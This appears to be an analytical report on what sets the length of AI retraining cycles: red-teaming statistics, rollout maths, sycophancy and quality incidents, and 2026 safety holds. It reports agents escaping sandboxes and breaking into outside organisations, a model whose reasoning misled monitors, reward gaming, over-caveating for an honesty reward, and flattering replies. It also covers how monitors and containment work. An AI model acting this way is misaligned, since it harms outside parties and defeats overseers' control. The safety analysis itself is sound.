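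Automated red-teaming is most developed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human experts' ideas. In tests on coding tasks, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model. The results below are for models that reason before answering and have no added safeguards.

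| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 0 of 40 |

The last row is only partial evidence of the newer models' robustness, because Shade learned its attacks against earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, and then used them on the newer ones. A zero shows that the old attacks no longer work, but an attacker trained against Mythos Preview itself might have done better. Anthropic similarly warns that fixed sets of attacks can create false confidence when a model resists known patterns but not new ones. The attacking system therefore has to be retrained for each new model, which adds a training run to the testing stage.

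OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It claims that Astra resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits this work along with human testing. Its overview doesn't include the number of attempts or the length of the rounds.

Automation has made less difference to judging results. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, and the one for Mythos 5 took over a hundred. If an assessment took 600 hours, 20 experts working eight hours a day would need almost four days, and 60 would need 10 hours each. Adding experts helps only while the company has enough people who understand the model, and those experts must also agree on what their findings mean.

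A queue builds up when AI produces material faster than people can judge it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement-learning tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case, and tasks that rewarded cheating began to accumulate faster than staff could remove or fix them. Anthropic eventually stopped changing the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the process. Even then, Anthropic found, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If an automated checker produces 1,000 flags a day and a reviewer can handle 50, the company needs 20 reviewers, and it needs more if the checker gets faster.

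AI might also judge the results. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in a November paper that AI judges can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models made by the same company. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares a model's judgement of AI safety research proposals with that of experienced researchers, and the model tested agreed with them in 60% of cases. Deciding whether a transcript shows a dangerous fault is a different task and may be easier. But testing depends on the doubtful cases, and a judge that is right only slightly more than half the time on those saves very little human work.

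A capable model can also mislead its judge. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic has also tried using AI at the last step of the process. Mythos Preview compared a near-final draft of the Mythos 5 alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions, looking for misleading claims or omissions. Mythos Preview judged the draft fair, though it mistakenly treated the assessment as its own. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but a little too positive. Researchers had to tell the model to ignore earlier reviews, because otherwise it found them and wrote something very similar.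 Using the model saved reading time, but people still decided whether its review was right.

AI helps most when there are huge numbers of records to review. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged, more than any team of people could have read. An AI agent had also carried out an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a group of transcripts that included one of the incidents. Anthropic found that group while preparing transcripts for METR.

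### Finding a fault, fixing it and testing again

Most of this time counts only once if the model passes. When testers find a serious fault, part of the work starts again. Let E be the length of one round of testing, R the time needed to find the cause and repair it, and k the number of repairs. The whole stage then takes

E + k × (R + E)

If a round of testing takes one day, and each repair takes three days and requires another round, the stage lasts one day with no repairs and nine days with two. If AI help cut each round of testing to six hours, the stage would still take 6.75 days with two repairs. Cutting each repair to one day instead would reduce it to five days.

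How long a repair takes depends on what has to change. When Mythos 5 proved weak against attacks in web browsers, Anthropic changed the safeguards around it, and the attack success rate fell from 6.5% to zero. The weights stayed the same, so earlier tests of the model's own behaviour still applied and the company could concentrate on testing the new safeguards.

Changing the weights is slower. During Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, staff noticed the model writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour. Redoing that training on the same chips would take about three more days. The new checkpoint would then need testing, including for faults the repair might have introduced.

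A retest can also be too small to show whether the repair worked. In the coding tests of Mythos 5, adding safeguards reduced successful attacks from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000 attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic found that this increase could easily be chance. Showing whether the safeguards helped would take many more attempts, and probably more scenarios. One clear transcript can show that a fault exists, but measuring a fault this rare before and after a repair takes far longer.

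## How long must a staged rollout last?

Some faults in a new model appear only after public release, so each step of a staged rollout has to last long enough for them to show up. Some show up once enough people have used the model, while others take a certain amount of time however many people use it.

### The steps of a rollout

The company might first send a randomly chosen 1% of users to the new model and leave the rest on the old one. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend starting small to catch glaring errors and then moving to an even split, which measures the difference most precisely. Each user keeps the same version across visits. Both versions run at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects the two groups alike. The company has to keep the old model running so that it can send users back if the new one does worse.

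LinkedIn has published unusually detailed figures on how long staged rollouts take, though for website features rather than language models. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, which on average took four steps of about six days each, or almost a month in all. Staff waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, which Xu and colleagues considered a mistake. The early steps are meant to catch serious damage, so the company can leave them as soon as the risk looks small. They advise spending at least a week at 50% to measure the effect. Afterwards, the company may stop for a day or less at 75% to check that its servers can handle the load. It may also keep about 5% of users on the old version for over a month to learn whether the effect lasts.

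Software can make the early decisions faster. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through an algorithm that estimated the risk each day and chose the next step. For 58% of them, it recommended expanding from 5% after a single day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those recommendations. The experiments that reached 50% did so in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The algorithm judged 29% of the 484 experiments too risky to reach 50%.

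A slow rollout can also lose more money than a fast one. Suppose a change cuts revenue by 1%. Releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks loses as much as 1.4 days at full release, and the company still can't detect a change that small. Releasing it to 50% for two days loses as much as one day at full release, and the company can detect the change. This reasoning applies to small, steady losses. If a new model might seriously hurt someone, a company has good reason to keep the first group small even if the measurement takes longer.

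Changing the model partway through a staged rollout can restart the rollout. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) notes that an updated feature should technically begin a new rollout, though teams often treat a feature with minor changes as the same one. A change is harder to call minor when further training has adjusted all of a model's weights.

### How many interactions does a comparison need?

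Let p be the rate at which something happens with the old model, such as a dissatisfied reply, and let δ be the smallest change in that rate that the company wants to detect. The usual rule for the number of interactions needed in each group, derived by Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/δ²

The 16 comes from two conventions. Even if the models are equally good, the difference between the two measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of

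SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Analysts normally count an observed difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone produces 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, so δ = 2.8 × SE. Solving for n gives n = 15.7 × p(1 − p)/δ², and Kohavi and colleagues round the 15.7 up to 16.

If 10% of interactions end in a dissatisfied follow-up, and the company wants to detect a relative fall of 3.13% in that rate, the improvement that Cursor measured for Composer, then δ is 0.00313. Each group needs 16 × 0.09/0.00313² ≈ 147,000 interactions. With an even split, a service with 30 million interactions a day collects enough data for both groups in 14 minutes, while a service with 2,000 a day needs 147 days.

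An uneven split needs more traffic than an even one because the rate measured in the smaller group is less certain. If a share q of users gets the new model, the total number of interactions needed is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). The times below are based on assumed traffic levels.

| Share on the new model | Interactions needed in total | At 30 million a day | At 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
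| 50% | 294,000 | 14 minutes | 3 days |
| 10% | 817,000 | 39 minutes | 8 days |
| 5% | 1.5 million | 74 minutes | 15 days |
| 1% | 7.4 million | 6 hours | 74 days |

At 1%, the smaller service can't measure an improvement of this size in any reasonable time, but it can still catch a bad failure. If the new model raised the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups from 10% to 15%, the company would probably know within half a day.

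The rule of three gives only the traffic needed to see a rare fault at least once. Detecting a change in the fault's rate takes far more: if a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, showing that a new model has doubled that rate takes at least 160,000 conversations in each group.

The formula also assumes that interactions are independent, but they aren't when one person supplies many of them. With 20 interactions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them (both assumed), the company needs 2.9 times as many interactions. Tracking many measures also raises the number needed. LinkedIn tracks more than 100 for each experiment, and about five of those would cross the 1.96 mark by chance. For most of them, Xu and colleagues use a stricter test, which can require a result that chance would produce once in 1,000 tries. At that level, the 16 in the formula becomes about 34.

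A company could save time by testing on smaller groups, but more of its apparent improvements would be false. Kohavi and colleagues describe a website test that ran for 35 days with about 80 visitors per group and reported a 337% improvement. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per group. Kohavi and colleagues also calculate that where only one change in ten really helps, 22% of apparent successes are false if groups are large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the groups are so small that the chance is 20%, more than half are false.

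### What more traffic can't shorten

A very large service could collect enough interactions during one lunch hour, but that sample would miss how people use the assistant at other times. People use an assistant differently on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, so Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running a test for at least one full week, preferably several. A one-day test also overrepresents heavy users, who are the most likely to appear on any given day. A rollout with a day at 1%, a day at 10% and a week at 50% therefore takes nine days, even for a service with unlimited traffic.

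After the first week, extra time adds less precision. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, observe that a test's duration has a less clear effect on precision than its size does. At LinkedIn, a test on 10% of users for one week gave a more precise result than a test on 5% for two weeks. One likely reason is that the second week mostly brings back the same people. Most of the staff whom Xu and colleagues polled had expected the two-week test to be more precise.

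Users also change their behaviour as they get used to something new. Interest in a novelty fades, and people need time to discover that a change is useful. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, in which a button that used to open Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and then gave up. Microsoft stopped the test partway through. In another test, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views rose sharply because they kept refreshing it.

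Chatbots pose the same problem. If users send more messages after an update, they may like the new model, or they may be repeating questions that it answered badly.

Software can detect that an effect is still changing. The method in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) looks for a steady trend in the daily results, and it found novelty effects that most experimenters had not expected. Measuring their size requires comparing people who have had the feature for a while with people who have just received it. Sadeghi and colleagues offer a test that works even in short experiments, but when it finds an effect, they usually recommend running the experiment longer. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes extrapolating from short experiments to long-term effects. That could save weeks, but early signals may no longer predict later behaviour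 when a model behaves in a new way.

The longest waits are for harms that build up through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Suppose that such a harm becomes measurable after 30 days of regular conversation. Even with 100 million users, the company can't detect it on day three. If it released the model to 95% of users without waiting and kept 5% on the old one for comparison, most users would be exposed to the harm before anyone could measure it. And if the company released an update every five hours, as Cursor does, users would receive 144 updates in those 30 days, and the comparison would show their combined effect but not which one caused the harm.

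### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI said the update's effects included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

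The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual test questions and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The test results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model on the basis of the test and trial results, despite the testers' impressions.

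The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On OpenAI's reported timeline, recognising the fault took about three days and the whole episode lasted about five.

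A larger trial might not have helped. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. With more traffic, it would have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered. The best warning came from a few experts after relatively few conversations. OpenAI did not say how long the trial lasted, so we can't tell whether users would have tired of the flattery in a longer one.

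A slower release would still have limited the damage. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Holding the update at 1% would have exposed about five million of them, probably enough to produce plenty of complaints, while everyone else kept the old version. Returning that 1% to the old model should also take much less than a day, because it would still be serving everyone else.

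OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial numbers look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase. The new tests can run alongside the existing ones, but an alpha phase adds time. OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback. This addresses the cause most directly, but it means waiting longer for feedback.

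### Quality faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. Changes to the software or settings around the models caused both, and the weights stayed the same. The accounts are still a good guide to timing, because the company had to notice that ordinary users were getting worse answers, find the cause and reverse it, as it would after releasing a bad checkpoint.

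The faults below and their dates come from two Anthropic reports. The first three are from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), and the rest are from *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| Fault | Went live | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
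| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Software chose the next word wrongly | 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | 9 and 17 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction made answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

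The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the start date of the third fault. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) also records a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and made the first fixes within days. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had found the causes and put a remedy in place for each by 12 September. The corrected routing took until 18 September to reach every cloud platform that offers Claude. More of the delay therefore came before the investigation than during it.

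The routing fault was hard to detect at first because it affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones. The fault would then raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.07%, and detecting that rise would take about 300,000 requests in each of two groups. By 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers, the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. At that level the complaint rate would be 2.4%, and fewer than 2,000 requests per group would be enough to detect the rise.

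Anthropic had plenty of requests but no unaffected group to compare them with. It tries new versions on small "canary" groups first, but the routing fault grew after an unrelated change. Comparing complaints with those from the previous week would not have separated the fault from everything else that had changed. Comparing the right servers with the wrong ones would have worked with about a hundred requests to each (on the same assumptions), but someone would have had to suspect the servers first.

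Anthropic gives other reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer could still pass a test. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. The word-selection error came and went depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden this error until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the fix because it thought it had solved the underlying problem. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

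In 2026, the delays had other causes. Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the decision. It did not have to trace the cause of the complaints, so most of those 34 days were a matter of choice.

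Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the program delete it on every later turn. The bug got past human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it when engineers tried to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

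The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately. It has since promised that any change that might reduce Claude's intelligence will get broader evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further. These precautions will make some releases slower.

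Fortune (2026) reports that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. Users had noticed the decline weeks before the company could explain it.

### Can AI monitoring find faults sooner?

AI can help most obviously with searching and tracing. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic had its automated reviewer check the code change that had caused the lost reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which change to examine. But the same review before release would have saved the whole 15 days.

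The evidence on monitoring after release is more indirect. In September 2025, Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve real users. When complaints came in 2026, it could immediately confirm that the systems running its models were working properly. The new evaluations may have helped, though Anthropic doesn't say so. They would not have caught the reasoning bug, because it was in Claude Code and appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

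AI systems could also read every complaint as it arrives, group similar ones, and check whether they began soon after a change. Anthropic said it lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in load balancing. If an automated system had made the link within a day, the routing fix might have come about five days earlier. To save most of the 30 days, the system would have had to find the fault when it affected 0.8% of requests, which is much harder.

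This kind of monitoring looks for patterns that someone could recognise as faults. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update produced plenty of data, but the data were misleading. An AI monitor that scored conversations for flattery would probably have helped, but OpenAI had not yet made a sycophancy check a condition of release. An AI reader with no list of faults might have noticed the change in tone, as some of the expert testers did, but the company would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

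When a harm builds up slowly, AI monitoring shortens only the time after the harm appears. Suppose a harm takes 30 days to appear and 10 more to recognise, trace and reverse. If AI help cuts the 10 days to one, the delay falls from 40 days to 31. Monitoring could use an early sign in place of the harm, just as training can use early signs in place of late outcomes, but someone would first have to watch at least one group of users for the full 30 days to check that the sign is reliable.

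## How much time do incidents and safety holds add?

Since July 2026, AI companies have repeatedly stopped training, internal use or release because a model behaved dangerously or looked capable of serious harm. These stops, called safety holds, last until the company has met some safety condition. Most retraining cycles don't have one, but a single hold can last longer than all the training and testing in a short cycle.

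### The stages of a response

After an incident, someone has to notice the problem, contain it (stop the model from doing more harm), find the cause, repair it, and show that the repair works. These stages overlap. A team usually contains a problem before it understands the cause, and it may restart some work while still repairing the rest. When the fault is in a released model, the company can often contain it by going back to the previous version, unless the model has already broken into someone else's computers. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

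In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the incident give dates for almost every step.

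The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its internal systems. The company connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

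OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repair had closed one route to the internet, but by early on 8 July agents had found another and were online again.

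Containing the incident took hours or days, depending on what counts as contained. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down a checkpoint it had missed.

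OpenAI took a day to connect the alert to Hugging Face and another 37 days to publish an explanation of the model's behavior, on 26 August. By then it had reviewed millions of records from training and testing. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up.

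### How long training stopped

OpenAI restarted much of its training before it published the explanation. Right after the incident, it had stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, 39 days after the company connected its agents to the breach. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some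 smaller experimental runs.

Part of the delay came from moving jobs one by one into more strictly isolated environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and on 18 August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. How long a job is held in a queue like this depends on its place in line. If, hypothetically, a team can move 10 of 100 jobs a day, the first jobs wait a day and the last wait ten.

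OpenAI also set targets for future incidents. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company meets both targets, a job that triggers one of these alerts will run for at most an hour after the monitors detect the problem. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours after the alert. The targets don't cover behaviour that the monitors miss.

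OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The effect on training time may be small. At Cassano's ratio of one chip generating episodes for every three that compute updates, 20% more work generating episodes adds 5% to the total work. A 7-day run on the same number of chips would take about 8 hours longer. Evaluation consists almost entirely of running the model, so it would need nearly 20% more computing.

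### When a model is too capable

OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in the same weeks, but for a different reason, as Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

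The company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It had to measure how dangerous the model was, then build and test safeguards, but in this case it had no fault to trace. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Astra never tried to attack off-limits systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests.

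The threshold probably added less than 27 days to Astra's cycle, because OpenAI would have done some of this testing before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company told the White House it planned to delay the release, but doesn't give the original date. A developer can prepare for this kind of hold by testing early checkpoints and building the safeguards before it needs them, but it can't prepare as well for a kind of incident it hasn't seen.

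### Later holds

Anthropic stopped some of its training after finding that Claude models had attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules. Anthropic's account, published on 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. Because the pause covered only those environments, the company could in principle use the same chips for safer training tasks.

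OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided to halt training on Friday 25 September. But in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI dated the pause from the incident and said training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on 20 September and widened the pause later, in which case much of its other training stopped for only about six days.

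During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting training. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models without internet access. This probably shortened the hold, because the company no longer had to show that each route to the internet was safe.

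Outside confirmation can take much longer than the repair. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* came out on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

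Some holds have no planned end. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had been due in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. If a company abandons a release like this, users benefit from that cycle only through a later model.

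In the most recent case, which began without an incident, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

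The companies reported the lengths below, except for those marked with an asterisk, which are upper limits calculated from the published dates.

| What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face incident | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Hugging Face incident | 39 days* |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Possible Critical capability | 27 days* |
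| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Attacks during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Internet access during training | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns before release | No end date |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Higher safety standard | At least 6 weeks |

### The average delay

If a cycle has a probability p of running into a hold, and the hold lasts L days, the average delay is

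p × L

A 10% chance of a 14-day hold adds an average of 1.4 days per cycle, though any single cycle loses either no time or two weeks. A company can use the average to plan its output over several years, but not to promise a customer an update next week.

The average rises when one hold stops several cycles. Take the company from the first section, which has four cycles under way at once. Suppose that each cycle has a 10% chance of triggering a 14-day hold. If the hold stops only the cycle that triggered it, the average delay is 1.4 days. But a flaw in a training environment that all the cycles share could stop all four, and each hold then costs 4 × 14 = 56 days of delay across them. One cycle in ten triggers such a hold, so the average is 5.6 days per cycle. With k cycles under way, it is

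k × p × L

The more a company overlaps its cycles, the more work a single hold can delay.

A hold can delay a release by less than its own length, because some later work can continue during it. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations that it would need before the restart anyway. Anthropic can also improve its training methods while its next pretraining run waits, so the resulting model may be better than if the run had started in November.

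OpenAI's two training pauses give a rough idea of how much time holds add. They lasted 14 and 11 days, which together is about 7.5% of the first 11 months of 2026. At that rate, a cycle that needs 20 working days would take about 21.6. Between 20 July and the end of November alone, the pauses took up about 19% of the time, and at that higher rate the same cycle would take about 24.6 days. The actual delay could be longer or shorter, because two pauses are too few for a reliable rate and neither stopped all of the company's work.

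Shortening the cycle reduces the average delay per cycle only if holds occur at a steady rate per month. A cycle half as long would then have half as many holds. If each new model instead has a 10% chance of a hold, a company that releases twice as many models will have twice as many holds a year. A live-feedback loop that normally updates a model every five hours would miss about 67 updates during a 14-day hold.

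### Which parts AI can speed up

AI has most clearly shortened the time it takes to notice an incident. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on records of the July incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the actual alert. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the test probably overstates how well they would detect a new one. The September incident is better evidence. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, according to OpenAI, a monitoring model caught it.

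On 27 June, responders had already linked the activity to the test but let it continue, so faster detection would not have helped. OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

Containment can now take seconds after someone, or a monitoring system, decides to stop a job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that in November the company announced Control Room, a central system that takes at most 35 seconds to stop a research job from producing more output. The delay comes from temporarily storing permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is working to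 reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, every request to a model stops until Control Room recovers. This is safer than letting jobs continue, but a fault in Control Room could stop a lot of training.

Repairs are more complicated because AI can find problems as well as fix them. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Claude is helping to write replacements for software from outside suppliers. If AI finds flaws faster than the company can fix them, a hold that lasts until every known flaw is fixed gets longer. That would slow the retraining cycle, though the company would be safer.

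AI agents can also test repairs, as they did in September, and a developer with more computing power can run more of them at once. But failing to find a way out doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI claimed only that it had not found an internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. People also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Despite heavy use of AI agents, the September pause lasted nearly as long as the one after the Hugging Face incident, though the two pauses covered different work, so the comparison is loose.

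Some checks that used to follow incidents are becoming part of every run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Raj reports that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If such a review takes one day per run, it saves time on average when it lowers the chance of a 14-day hold by more than about 7 percentage points.

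### Will more capable models bring more holds?

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. According to KTVU's list of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between 21 July and 18 September that their models had broken into outside organisations. More capable models are better at finding ways out of a test environment, so a safeguard that worked for one model may fail for the next.

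But the disclosures came closer together than the events. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, and Google reported this only after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it. Anthropic found its cases by searching old test runs. Companies are now looking harder, so they will find more cases.

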